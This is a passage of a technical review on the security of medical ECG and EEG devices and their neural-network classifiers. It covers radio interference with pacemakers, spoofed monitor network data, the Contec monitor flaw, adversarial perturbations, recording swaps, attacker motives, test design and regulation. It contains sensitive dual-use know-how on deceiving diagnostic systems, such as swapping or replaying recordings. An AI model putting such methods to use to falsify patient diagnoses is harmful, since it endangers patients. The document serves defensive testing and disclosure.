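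Newer hardware work is scarce. *Frequency Interception and Manipulation Vulnerabilities in Myoelectric-Computer Interface Signal Transmission*, a Virginia Tech master's thesis (Szczesniak, 2025), covers interfaces that read muscle signals rather than heart or brain signals. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial from 2025 or 2026 that adds a computed adversarial perturbation to the live signal of a commercial ECG, EEG or pulse sensor. Bagley and colleagues reviewed the security of neurotechnology in July 2026 and found "concerningly little research" in the field as a whole. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Ono and colleagues used a laptop, a hobbyist's board and an audio mixer, and Bagley and colleagues put the price of basic tools for disturbing a chip with electromagnetic pulses at under a few hundred dollars.

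## Attacks on real medical devices and whether an attacker would need adversarial examples

Ono and colleagues had to wire their attack into the recorder, and most of their pulses still failed to produce the label they wanted. Other researchers have misled real medical equipment with much cruder signals, or with false data on a network, without having to fool a neural network. What each case proves depends on whether it is a vulnerability (a flaw somebody could exploit), a demonstration (somebody exploiting a flaw under test conditions), or harm to an actual patient. These are easy to confuse because a notice about a flaw usually lists the worst that could result.

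### Radio interference with heart devices

In *Ghost Talk* (2013), Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues tested whether electromagnetic interference could cause false sensor readings. Wires pick up small voltages from the fields around them. These mostly don't affect digital circuits, whose signals are measured in volts. But a heartbeat measures only about a millivolt at the skin, so a small stray voltage can pass for part of an ECG.

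If $s(t)$ is the true signal and $m(t)$ is the voltage that the attacker induces, the device records

$$s'(t) = s(t) + m(t)$$

An adversarial perturbation is also added to the true signal $s$, but it is much smaller than $s$. Foo Kune and colleagues wanted the injected signal $m$ to be so much larger than $s$ that the device would in effect record only $m$. Their attacker knows the device's make and model but doesn't need the parameters of any classifier. A nurse or a neural network that reads the signal afterwards receives the false one.

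The researchers connected an ordinary ECG machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. Untreated, this condition kills within minutes. To make up for a weak transmitter, they left two of the machine's leads disconnected and placed them within 5 centimetres of the antenna. After a minute or two, the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats a minute. The printout still showed the fibrillation alongside the false beats, so a person reading the whole trace might have caught the error.

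They also tested a pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators, which can pace the heart too. These devices hold back their pacing pulses when they sense the heart beating on its own, so a false heartbeat can stop them from pacing a heart that needs it. A defibrillator gives a shock when it senses a dangerous rhythm, so a false fibrillation signal can trigger one. The table gives the median of the largest distances at which the interference worked, with an amplifier of about 10 watts.

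| Device | Pacing stopped, open air | Shock triggered, open air | Pacing stopped, all in salt water | Pacing stopped, only lead tips in salt water | Pacing stopped, synthetic human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic Adapta (pacemaker) | 1.40 m | not applicable | no | 3 cm | not tested |
| Medtronic InSync Sentry | 1.57 m | 1.67 m | no | 5 cm | 8 cm |
| Boston Scientific Cognis 100-D | 1.34 m | no | no | not tested | not tested |
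| St. Jude Promote | 0.68 m | no | no | not tested | not tested |

The long distances all come from tests on devices in open air. When the researchers submerged a whole device and its leads in salt water to simulate the body, it kept pacing. Their abstract gives a range of under 5 centimetres for full submersion, but the effects at a few centimetres came from tests with only the lead tips in the water. The 8-centimetre result comes from two trials on a synthetic human with salt water circulating through a partial model heart. The experiment therefore doesn't show that someone across a table could stop a patient's pacemaker, though Foo Kune and colleagues point out that a well-funded attacker could use stronger equipment. The distances are also a poor guide to current implants, because the devices with a stated age date from 2005 to 2007.

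One of the proposed defences checks for pulses that don't fit the heart's refractory period, the short time after a beat when the tissue can't respond to another. This could expose invented heartbeats, but it would be less useful against a small perturbation added to genuine beats, because the perturbation doesn't change their timing.

### False vital signs on a hospital network

*80 to 0 in Under 5 Seconds* (McKee, 2018) describes how researchers at the security company McAfee falsified the data on a central monitoring station, where one person watches the vital signs of many patients. They bought a bedside monitor and a compatible station on eBay, both made around 2004. Several local hospitals confirmed that these models were still in use. In place of a patient, the researchers used an ECG simulator that cost less than $100.

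The monitor sent unencrypted data to the station, which did little to verify the sender. In one test, the researchers replaced the monitor on the network with a hobbyist computer that played back a heartbeat of 80 beats a minute, and the station accepted it. In another, they left the monitor connected, intercepted its data and sent the station a heart rate of 180 instead, while the bedside monitor continued to show the true rate.

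An attacker would have to be on the same network and know how the devices communicate. The false data would also have to convince the staff. Shaun Nordeck, a doctor who advised the team, thought this quite possible. He expected the short break in the signal during a swap to go unnoticed, because patients often disturb their electrodes when they move or change clothes. A brief false rhythm would normally lead a nurse or technician to call a doctor, who would ask for a printout from the same station. A further ECG might not contradict the printout, because even a real intermittent rhythm would probably not show up on it. The patient could have a longer stay, more tests and drugs with side effects.

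All of that is a doctor's prediction, as the experiment involved no patient. It still shows a weakness in human review. A reviewer can correct a machine's label only if they see the true trace, and the doctor in Nordeck's example would see the attacker's version.

McAfee recommends encryption, authentication and an isolated network. Those measures would also hinder anyone trying to add an adversarial perturbation on the same link.

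### Flaws in monitors that hospitals use

In *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (January 2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported on a more recent product, a monitor that hospitals and clinics in the United States and the European Union use to track ECG, blood pressure and other vital signs. All three versions of the monitor's software that CISA examined contained a function that would contact a fixed internet address belonging to a university, overwrite the monitor's files with any files stored there, and keep no record of what it had replaced.

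CISA also set up a simulated network with a made-up patient, a blood pressure cuff, an oxygen sensor and an ECG attachment. When the monitor started, it connected to the simulated address and began sending patient data and sensor readings. CISA saw the monitor try to reach the real address but observed no communication with it, so the data leak was demonstrated only on the test network. The fact sheet describes no test in which anyone altered a reading, so the claim that an attacker could do so is a reasonable inference from the code.

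A separate CISA advisory gives the flaws a severity score of 9.3, which is not a count of attacks, and warns that someone could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once. The security company Claroty disputes the word "backdoor". Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concludes that the cause is most likely an insecure design. One of the company's reasons, SecurityWeek reports, is that the product's own documentation mentions the address. The dispute is mainly about intent, because a careless design can also let an intruder in, and Claroty agrees that the risk to patients and hospital networks is great.

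The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) states that the agency was not aware of any incidents, injuries or deaths related to these flaws. In July 2025, the FDA announced a patch that removes the monitor's networking, so staff can only read it at the bedside. In August 2026, Senator Rick Scott cited the monitor in calling for a ban on federal health money for hospitals that buy Chinese-made devices. National Herald's *US senator seeks ban on federal funds for Chinese-made medical devices* repeats the FDA's statement and mentions no new incident.

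CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* is a newer vulnerability notice, covering two models of a home monitor for people with implanted heart devices. It warns that flaws in the monitor could let someone manipulate how it works. The severity score is 7.0, and unlike the Contec summary, this one doesn't describe the flaws as remotely exploitable. CISA (2026) listed an update to the notice in May 2026.

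An attacker who replaced a monitor's software could make it display any heartbeat and any alarm. Computing a perturbation to fool a downstream classifier would take a lot of work and give the attacker less control.

### Why not replace the recording?

The same objection applies to most of the experiments on ECG networks, because they let the attacker edit the stored recording. Somebody who can add a perturbation to a file can usually overwrite the file. To make a healthy person's ECG come out as AF, the attacker could replace it with an AF recording from the PhysioNet data. The classifier would label that recording correctly, and the label would be wrong only because the recording belongs to someone else. This swap requires no gradients, surrogate model or long series of queries. Training the network to resist perturbations doesn't prevent it, and a more accurate network makes it more reliable.

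Chen and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that an ECG is often as individual as a fingerprint, so a system can detect a swapped recording by comparing it with earlier ones from the same patient. A subtle perturbation preserves the personal features of the heartbeat. Bagley and colleagues cite work showing that newer machine-learning methods can identify the people behind supposedly anonymous ECGs with high accuracy, which supports the premise that ECGs are individual.

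The reply only works if the system compares the new recording with earlier ones and has earlier ones on file. The check can also fail. Attackers fooled the Nymi wristband by imitating its wearers' heartbeats. Nor can the check detect a replay of the patient's own old recording. AF often comes and goes, so a patient with AF may well have normal traces on file, and an attacker can replay one to hide an episode. A reliable timestamp or a digital signature from the recorder could expose the replay, but either would also expose an edited file.

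Chen and colleagues' argument is stronger when the attacker wants to cause a false alarm. A person who has never had AF has no AF recording to replay, so the attacker needs somebody else's, or an artificial one that resembles the victim's heartbeat. If the system checks identity, perturbing the victim's own recording may be easier.

Swapping the ECG is often the better way to get past human review, the other obstacle that might make an attacker prefer a subtle change. A swapped ECG is a genuine recording of the rhythm the attacker wants, so unlike an adversarial example, it misleads a cardiologist too. The table compares the options for an attacker who can write to the file or the result.

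| What the attacker does | Label from the classifier | Comparison with the patient's earlier ECGs | Cardiologist who reads the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps in another person's ECG | The one the attacker wants | Likely to expose it | Misled |
| Replays the patient's own old ECG | The one the attacker wants, if such a recording exists | Passes | Misled |
| Adds a subtle perturbation | The one the attacker wants, if the attack works | Should pass | Reads the true rhythm |
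| Changes only the stored label | Correct, then overwritten | Passes | Reads the true rhythm |

An adversarial perturbation achieves little if a cardiologist reads every trace before anyone acts on it. It is most useful where software makes the decision alone and a person may look at the recording later. An auditor who pulls the file would find the right patient's heartbeat with a wrong label, which looks like a software error, whereas a swapped recording, if noticed, looks like fraud. This deniability is probably the best practical reason to use an adversarial example. Changing the stored label would leave the same mismatch, but an auditor could then get the correct answer by rerunning the classifier, which would give the wrong answer every time on a perturbed file.

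Chen and colleagues also suggest that some attackers would interfere with the live signal to avoid leaving digital evidence. This is an advantage over editing a file, but an attacker can get it without adversarial perturbations. If a healthy friend wears the patient's monitor for a day, the recorder produces an authentic file of the friend's heartbeat, with no digital traces of tampering.

### Who would gain, and what else they could do

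Both ECG teams take financial motives most seriously. Chen and colleagues, citing Finlayson and colleagues (2018), expect the output of medical networks to be used in billing and reimbursement, which would let a doctor or hospital exaggerate symptoms for profit. They give the real example of a cardiologist convicted in a "fountain of youth" billing scam. The conviction is evidence that doctors commit billing fraud, but not that one would attack a classifier to do it.

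Ono and colleagues go through the possible attackers more systematically, for an imagined future system in which patients wear recorders at home, a central classifier labels the heartbeats, and health workers act on the results. The possible attackers are patients, hospital personnel, device manufacturers, and outside organisations such as pharmacies and insurers. Ono and colleagues expect all four groups to be capable of some black-box attack, because the data for training a surrogate are public. They expect only healthcare providers with inside access to have white-box knowledge.

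A patient might want to hide an arrhythmia to avoid paying for procedures or drugs, at some risk to their own health. Patients keep the recorder for days, so they have easy access to it. However, they need the false normal result that Ono and colleagues did not test, and they need it for every abnormal beat, since a single beat classified as abnormal could reveal the arrhythmia. Lending the recorder to someone healthy is free and requires no knowledge of the classifier. A system that checks identity would make this harder, and a patient with a good surrogate model might then have a use for a perturbation. But the patient could also take the recorder off during an episode, which requires no surrogate.

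Hospital staff have the opposite motive, to charge for treatment that a patient doesn't need. They maintain the devices, may know how the classifier works, and often review the trace. Ono and colleagues observe that the specialist who might notice their pulses could also be the attacker, which makes an insider a more likely culprit. That is true, but a doctor who controls the review can also write a false diagnosis. A perturbation would help only if the doctor's word were not enough, for example because an insurer runs its own software on the ECG before paying.

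Even then, it would be easier for the doctor to keep recording a healthy patient until the software makes a mistake than to compute gradients. Suppose the insurer's software mistakes one normal recording in 50 for AF, and that its mistakes are independent. After 35 recordings of 30 seconds each, which take less than 20 minutes, the chance of at least one false AF label is $1 - 0.98^{35}$, or about 51%. Errors on one person's heart are not independent, so some patients would produce a false label quickly and others never would, but a dishonest doctor can choose the patient. The doctor needs to see the software's answers, as in a query attack, but far fewer of them, and the chosen recording would be genuine.

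Manufacturers have the most access. Ono and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could build a small injection circuit into its recorders, switch it on over the network, and share the profits with a hospital. If the manufacturer also supplies the classifier, it can program the false result directly. If another company runs the classifier, the manufacturer could have the recorder send an invented heartbeat instead of a perturbed one. Perturbing the real heartbeat would help the manufacturer only if somebody later compared the traces with the patient's real heartbeat. Bagley and colleagues describe similar dangers in the supply chain of brain devices, where an attacker could tamper with the built-in software or swap a device for an identical-looking counterfeit. They consider the swap less technically demanding and equally effective.

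Insurers and pharmacies may have the most money at stake but hardly any contact with the recorder, so Ono and colleagues doubt they could act alone and see them as partners in a conspiracy. Either could commit fraud with fewer technically skilled people than the attack requires. An insurer could adjust the rules of its own checking software to refuse claims dishonestly, and a pharmacy could pay a doctor for prescriptions.

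Criminals with no part in the patient's care don't fit any of the four types. They could intercept recordings on the way to a server, as in one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, but a wrong diagnosis for a stranger is hard to turn into money. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, is much easier to profit from. Bagley and colleagues cite more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks across all kinds of victims from January to September 2025, up nearly 50% in a year. An attacker who has got into a hospital's network and wants money therefore has more reason to use ransomware than to perturb ECGs. Perturbing ECGs is more useful to an attacker who wants to hurt a particular patient without being noticed, provided that no clinician reads the trace.

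### Why a real case could go unnoticed

Attacks that stop a machine or leak its data are more likely to appear in incident records than attacks that change a label. For example, the FDA asks people to report problems with the Contec monitor and tells staff to look for mismatches between the displayed vital signs and the patient's condition. That check could miss a perturbed ECG, which can be mislabeled even when the heart rate and the trace both look right.

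Even when a doctor notices the wrong label, ordinary error is the obvious explanation. Ono and colleagues' network, for example, mislabelled some of a healthy volunteer's beats without any attack. An investigator who suspected an attack would want the stored recording, the exact version of the classifier that read it and, ideally, an independent recording from the same moment. The investigator could then test whether the label depends on a small, oddly shaped component that the other recording lacks. A hospital that keeps only the final report cannot run this test, so a lack of reported cases would tell it little about whether an attack had happened there.

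## What evidence would show that a deployed system is at risk

A real attack could not appear in incident records at all, so evidence about deployed systems has to come mostly from experiments. The table compares the main ones on ECG and EEG classifiers.

| Experiment | Model attacked | Who trained it | What the attacker had | Queries | Point of entry | Human review | Deployed product tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
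| Han and colleagues | 13-layer ECG network | Same team, from a published design | All parameters | None | Stored recording | Two clinicians compared pairs | No |
| Chen and colleagues, edited file | 34-layer ECG network | Andreotti and colleagues | All parameters | None | Stored recording | Three cardiologists read 48 traces | No |
| Chen and colleagues, live signal | Same network | Andreotti and colleagues | All parameters | None | Simulated injection | None | No |
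| Lam and colleagues | Same network | Andreotti and colleagues | Final label | 31,564 per recording on average | Stored recording | Two physicians | No |
| Nemoto and colleagues | Copy of Hannun and colleagues' network | Same team | Final label | Limit of 2,500 to 15,000 per recording | Stored recording | None | No |
| Zhang and Wu | Three EEG networks | Same team | Parameters, training data or labels, depending on the test | Only to train the black-box substitute | After preprocessing | None | No |
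| Zhang and colleagues | Two kinds of EEG speller | Same team | Classifier details and the user's EEG | None | Stored recording | None | No |
| Ono and colleagues | ECG network for single heartbeats | Same team, from a published design | All parameters | None | Wire inside a home-made recorder | None | No |
| *SW-ProxyCE* | 40 EEG models built on public encoders | Same team | Public encoder and labelled examples | None | After filtering and standardisation | None | No |

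The last column is "No" in every row. Armengol-Urpi and colleagues did attack commercial EEG equipment, but with false brain waves instead of adversarial examples. Whenever clinicians looked at altered traces, the attackers had edited stored recordings, so none of these experiments follows a perturbation from the electrode to a doctor's reading.

### From a success rate to a risk

A white-box success rate covers only one of the conditions that must hold before an attack affects a patient. The chance that an attempt changes a clinical decision is a product of conditional probabilities:

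$$P = P(A)\cdot P(M\mid A)\cdot P(T\mid A,M)\cdot P(S\mid A,M,T)\cdot P(R\mid A,M,T,S)\cdot P(D\mid A,M,T,S,R)$$

$A$ means that the attacker can alter the patient's signal, and $M$ means that the perturbation fools the attacker's own model. $T$ (transfer) means that it also fools the product's classifier, and $S$ means that it still fools that classifier after passing through the product's signal chain. $R$ means that the wrong result gets past the rejection rules and any human reviewer, and $D$ means that somebody then makes a different clinical decision.

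Every number in the next table is invented. The outsider has a surrogate model and tries to inject a perturbation at the electrodes. The insider works in the hospital, has copied the product's parameters and can edit recordings after filtering.

| Condition | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Can alter the signal | 5% | 100% |
| Fools the attacker's own model | 99% | 99% |
| Also fools the product's classifier | 30% | 100% |
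| Survives the signal chain | 20% | 100% |
| Escapes rejection rules and review | 50% | 50% |
| Changes a clinical decision | 40% | 40% |
| All of these | 0.06% | 20% |

Both attackers have a white-box success rate of 99%, but the outsider changes a decision in about one attempt in 1,700 and the insider in one in five. The insider has the target model itself, so the attack is certain to transfer, and editing the data after filtering bypasses the signal chain. If the insider also reviews the trace, only the rejection rules could still catch the attack. If that raised the chance of escaping detection from 50% to 90%, the insider would change a decision in 36% of attempts.

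Ono and colleagues reason similarly, though without numbers. They see little scope for a black-box attack on a physical device because even their white-box pulses mostly failed. However, the insider could also swap the recording, so the insider's 20% doesn't measure the extra risk that adversarial examples create.

Multiplying rates from separate experiments can give the wrong answer even if each rate is correct. Suppose half of an attacker's perturbations are large and half are small. The large ones transfer 60% of the time and escape review 20% of the time, while the small ones transfer 10% of the time and escape review 90% of the time. Separate experiments would find that 35% transfer on average and 55% escape review, which multiply to about 19%. But the share that does both is only $(0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.9)/2$, or 10.5%. Researchers therefore have to follow the same perturbations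 through every step of the attack.

Once the outsider has access, each recording has a 1.2% chance of ending in a changed decision, and repeated attempts raise the overall chance. The attempts are not independent, because whether a perturbation transfers depends mostly on the two models, which stay the same from one day to the next. If perturbations either always transfer to the product's classifier (a 30% chance) or never do, the chance of at least one changed decision over 60 recordings is 27%. It would be 51% if the attempts were independent.

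Access is the one condition for an attack that a laboratory cannot measure. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers seeking to market a device, takes the position that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. It recommends assessing exploitability instead, meaning whether someone could make use of a weakness. A manufacturer can assume the worst case or justify a milder assessment. If a penetration tester (someone who tries to break into a product with permission) exploits a weakness, the FDA expects that doing so will probably become easier for attackers over the life of the device.

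That is a good reason not to use the chain as a forecast, but it still works as a list of things to test, with access treated as an assumption. The FDA gives the example of assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay data. If a product sends filtered recordings over that network without protection, access and the signal chain are no longer obstacles for the outsider. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the risk per attempt rises from 0.06% to 5.9%.

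### Fixing the threat model before the test

Testers should write down the threat model before they see any results. It has to include the product and its software version, along with the attacker's goal, knowledge, feedback and point of entry. It also needs limits on the number of attempts and the size of the perturbation, given in millivolts at the electrode for an ECG.

If a team doesn't choose its comparisons and outcome in advance, it can nearly always find something to report if it is determined to. Twelve pairs of true and target classes at five perturbation sizes give 60 comparisons. If a perturbation has no real effect and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, the team should expect about three "successful" attacks. The choice of outcome also matters, since Ono and colleagues' V pulse did badly as a targeted attack but well at causing any false alarm.

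In tests of attacks on a rhythm detector, a sensible main outcome would be whether the detector misses atrial fibrillation (AF) in a patient who has it. False AF labels could be a separate outcome with its own trials.

### Testing transfer between reproductions

Researchers can begin without access to a deployed product. They would train a surrogate model using a published ECG classifier design, compute adversarial perturbations on the surrogate, and test those perturbations on other models. One target model should differ from the surrogate only in the patients whose recordings it was trained on. Others should each differ only in the sensor, the preprocessing or the design, and a final one should differ in all four. Researchers need to train several versions of each target from different random starting parameters, because that difference alone can make two networks trained on identical data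 disagree.

Testing whether attacks transfer between models trained on different data would fill a gap in existing work. Cong and colleagues note in *SW-ProxyCE* that transfer studies on EEG typically change the model's architecture, but often assume that the surrogate and the target were trained on the same or closely matched data. An attacker's data is unlikely to match a company's private recordings from its own sensor that closely.

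The researchers should store each altered recording in millivolts and let every target apply its own resampling, filters and normalisation. Otherwise the test gives the attacker direct access to the network's input, which few real attackers would have. They should also run the clean recordings through each target first and count only those it labels correctly. Suppose a target labels 400 clean AF recordings correctly, then labels 60 of them "normal" after the attack and 12 "normal" after ordinary noise is added instead. The transfer rate is 15%, of which 12 percentage points are due to the shape of the perturbation.

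The PhysioNet 2017 data include at most 771 AF recordings, so holding back 300 for the attack would leave only about 60% of them for training the models. A separate collection for the attack would be better, provided that the targets still classify its clean recordings well.

If attacks rarely transferred between reproductions, they would be less likely to succeed against a product, though a particular product might still resemble the surrogate more than the reproductions do. Testers could also learn from the results how large a perturbation must be to transfer, which would help them choose what to try on the device.

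### Playing signals into a cleared device

The testers would next buy a device that regulators have cleared for sale and play stored recordings into it through a patient simulator. They shouldn't open the device or ask the manufacturer for a special version. No patient needs to take part at this point.

The testers should again play clean recordings first, because the playback equipment alone could distort the signal enough to change a label. They should choose recordings with heart rates that the product accepts, and measure the voltage at the electrodes to check that the perturbation is as large as intended. To test an attack on a live signal, they should start each perturbation at a random point in the heartbeat.

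Every recording then needs a noise control. If $\delta$ is the perturbation and $n$ is random noise, the testers can give the noise the same energy by scaling it:

$$n' = n \cdot \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\lVert n \rVert_2}$$

White noise of the same size as the perturbation isn't quite enough as a control if the device filters the signal. At 300 samples a second, white noise spreads its energy evenly up to 150 Hz, so a filter that keeps 0.5 to 40 Hz leaves only about a quarter of it. A smooth perturbation may pass almost unchanged. The classifier would then receive much weaker noise than perturbation, and the comparison would overstate how much the attack's effect depends on its design. The control should therefore have the same energy as the perturbation at each frequency. Testers can produce it by keeping the strength of each frequency in the perturbation and randomising its phase.

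Testers should play the clean, noisy and altered versions in random order, with an operator who doesn't know which is which. They should play each version several times, because the same recording may get different labels on different plays even without an attack. A rule such as "the wrong label in at least four plays out of five" would distinguish a dependable attack from an unstable device. With 300 recordings, three versions and five plays of 30 seconds, the series would take 37.5 hours of recording, which is tedious but well within reach of a university laboratory.

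"Inconclusive" has to be an outcome of its own. The next table shows invented results for 100 AF recordings.

| Version | "AF" | "Normal" | "Inconclusive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| With matched noise | 84 | 3 | 13 |
| With the perturbation | 50 | 12 | 38 |

The device failed to detect AF in 50% of the altered recordings, but an attacker who wanted to hide AF succeeded in 12%, and noise alone accounts for 3 of those 12 percentage points. If users record again after every inconclusive result, and the attack continues with the same odds each time, 12 out of 62 users, or 19%, end up with "normal". These figures are all correct, but they describe different harms, and reporting only the 50% would make the result look more impressive. The attack also caused 25 more inconclusive results than noise did, which is a harm too.

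If the product lets users export the recorded trace, the testers can learn why an attack failed by feeding that trace to the surrogate. If the surrogate still makes the mistake, the perturbation survived the electrode and any filtering before the export, so either the attack didn't transfer to the product's classifier, or later processing or the rejection rules stopped it. If the surrogate now gives the right label, recording probably destroyed the perturbation. This also checks the equipment, because results from a set-up that can't deliver a working attack even to a vulnerable research network are weak evidence about the product.

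The simulator reproduces only attacks at the electrodes. If the threat model assumes an attacker on the link between the sensor and the phone, testers should alter the data there instead. EEG products with many electrodes would be harder to test than those with only a few, because the simulator must be able to play a separate waveform on each channel.

Before publishing a successful attack, the testers should involve the regulator and give the manufacturer time to investigate and fix the weakness, a practice called coordinated disclosure. US law requires makers of internet-capable devices to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities that includes this practice, and the FDA suggests that the procedures could cover weaknesses found by outside researchers. A classifier may take longer to fix than ordinary software because the manufacturer might have to retrain it and recheck its accuracy. The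 testers could publish the method and success rates first and withhold the working perturbations until users have the update.

### Adding clinicians

Clinicians should join the test only after the testers know which altered signals the device mislabels. Each clinician would diagnose one trace at a time from a mix of clean, noisy and altered recordings, without knowing that an attack is under way. Their disagreement on the clean traces gives the baseline. For the same 600 readings, twelve clinicians reading 50 traces each would give better evidence about clinicians in general than two reading 300 each.

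A clinician's diagnosis doesn't show what they would do in practice, where they see the classifier's label next to the trace and might defer to it. Testers should therefore show clinicians both and ask what they would do next. Three combinations are useful: the clean trace with the right label, the clean trace with the wrong label, and the altered trace with the wrong label. If clinicians make the same mistakes with the wrong label whether the trace is clean or altered, the harm comes from trusting the classifier. If they make more mistakes with the altered trace, the perturbation is also affecting how they read it, and some of the supposed adversarial examples are partly forgeries that mislead people as well as the classifier.

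Tests of a consumer product should involve ordinary users instead of clinicians. The testers could ask whether someone with palpitations would still see a doctor after the app reported a normal rhythm.

### What no successes in 300 trials means

Suppose the attack never works on the device. If its true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

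$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an attack never succeeds in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 3% after 100 trials without a success, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. The exact formula is better for small numbers. For the 12 altered recordings per metric that Chen and colleagues showed to cardiologists, it gives an upper limit of 22% on the rate of changed readings.

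The trials have to be independent, and it is easy to count ones that aren't. Five plays of one recording, for example, share the patient, the heartbeat and the perturbation. A common correction divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of trials per patient and $r$ is the correlation between them. With 30 recordings from each of ten patients and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials count as about 19 independent ones, and the upper limit is roughly 15% instead of 1%. Trials that reuse a perturbation have the same problem. Chen and colleagues' simulated live attack used only ten perturbations per pair of classes, so even its huge number of trials leaves some doubt about how an eleventh would do.

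Whether a success rate of at most 1% is low enough depends on how many recordings the attacker can alter. Someone who can alter only one patient's recording might not bother with such an attack, but an attacker with access to 10,000 recordings on a server could still cause up to about 100 wrong labels.

A test large enough to rule out a high success rate may still be too small to show that a few successes come from the design of the perturbation. Suppose an attack succeeds in 12 of 300 trials, or 4%, with a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 7%. If matched noise causes six wrong labels in another 300 trials, the difference is 2 percentage points, or about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

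### Why a failed attack does not prove safety

The 1% limit applies only to the attack that the testers tried, under their threat model, on one version of the software. Another attack might do better. Random testing can miss a successful attack even on the toy classifier described earlier, whose input has three samples, compared with 9,000 in a 30-second ECG. Of the eight ways to move those three samples up or down by 0.05, only one changes the label, so a tester who picked ten patterns at random would miss it about 26% of the time.

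We can prove that the toy classifier's label for the signal is safe from small enough perturbations. Its weights are 1, −2 and 1, so if no sample moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the score can't change by more than $4\varepsilon$. The signal scores −0.1, so no perturbation with $\varepsilon$ below 0.025 can change its label. Researchers can calculate similar guarantees for some neural networks, but this is much harder, and the guaranteed limit is often far below the size at which known attacks start to work.

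Without a proof, the most convincing evidence of safety would come from a test that gives the attackers every advantage. The manufacturer could give an independent team the classifier's parameters and a description of the filters, and let it design new attacks after seeing why the earlier ones failed. This would remove most of the uncertainty about transfer. If the team still couldn't change the label at realistic voltages, an outsider with a surrogate would probably do no better. A public test of a purchased device is weaker evidence of safety, but it can still show that somebody can fool the product. One wrong label is enough, provided that the testers can reproduce it and that matched noise doesn't cause it.

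An update can change the test result in either direction. The FDA recommends security testing at regular intervals after release, for example once a year, and that schedule would suit this kind of test too.

### What regulators ask for

None of the main American and European texts requires manufacturers to run a test like this one, but all of them allow it.

The FDA issued its current premarket cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing the June 2025 version. The guidance is not binding, but section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is. That section covers "cyber devices", meaning devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA counts Bluetooth or a USB port as the ability to connect, so many ECG and EEG products should qualify. Their makers must have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the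 device is secure, but the FDA doesn't interpret this as a requirement to test for adversarial examples.

Adversarial examples don't appear in the guidance's section on testing. The FDA recommends tests with malformed and unexpected inputs, fuzz testing (which feeds a program random or broken data) and penetration testing. Fuzz testing would very likely miss an adversarial ECG, because it is a valid recording with plausible voltages and random changes almost never go in the direction that fools the classifier. Penetration testing could find one if the testers looked for it, so it helps that the FDA wants the reports to state the testers' independence and expertise, as well as the scope, duration, methods and results.

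The threat model can lead more directly to a proper test. The FDA recommends that manufacturers provide evidence that their controls work against the threats they identify. A company that lists altered signals as a threat and claims that its filters or rejection rules stop them should therefore have test results to support the claim. A company that leaves altered signals out of its threat model may never have to address them unless an FDA reviewer raises the issue.

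The FDA also recommends that manufacturers analyse how an attack could harm many patients at once, such as by making all the bedside monitors on a network restart together. A perturbation that works on most people's heartbeats seems to belong in that analysis. Another recommendation is to give users a list of the software components in a device. If that list named a public EEG encoder, it would give a starting point to both independent testers and attackers using the method in *SW-ProxyCE*.

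The FDA addresses attacks on AI more explicitly in its draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). According to the law firm Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the draft lists "model evasion" as a threat, which includes crafting inputs to deceive a model. Adversarial ECGs and EEGs fit that description. Another law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, describes evasion as one of the risks for makers of cyber devices to address when they apply to market a product.

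However, the draft is not binding, and in July 2026 the FDA's website still labelled it "Not for implementation". MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that it was among the documents the agency might finalise if it had the resources. Even a final version would only make recommendations. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, mentions AAMI CR515:2025, a document on threat modelling for machine-learning medical devices that manufacturers can use in the meantime.

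Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, creates a legal duty to address adversarial attacks, which the FDA's guidance does not. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. It names adversarial examples and calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks "where appropriate". But it prescribes no particular test, success rate or sample size. A manufacturer could argue that encryption and a locked-down recorder are the appropriate measures for its product, and that might well be true against an attacker on the network.

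The duty does not apply to medical devices yet. The EU postponed it in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products already covered by EU safety law, and the law firm CMS lists medical devices among these products. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, must comply from 2 December 2027.

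Even the 2028 date may not settle what makers of ECG and EEG software have to do. The European Commission can limit the AI Act's application where the law for a particular kind of product has similar requirements, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the Commission has also proposed revising the medical device rules to make them the primary framework for AI in devices. If that happens, the details of any test for adversarial examples may be set by device law and its technical standards instead of the AI Act.
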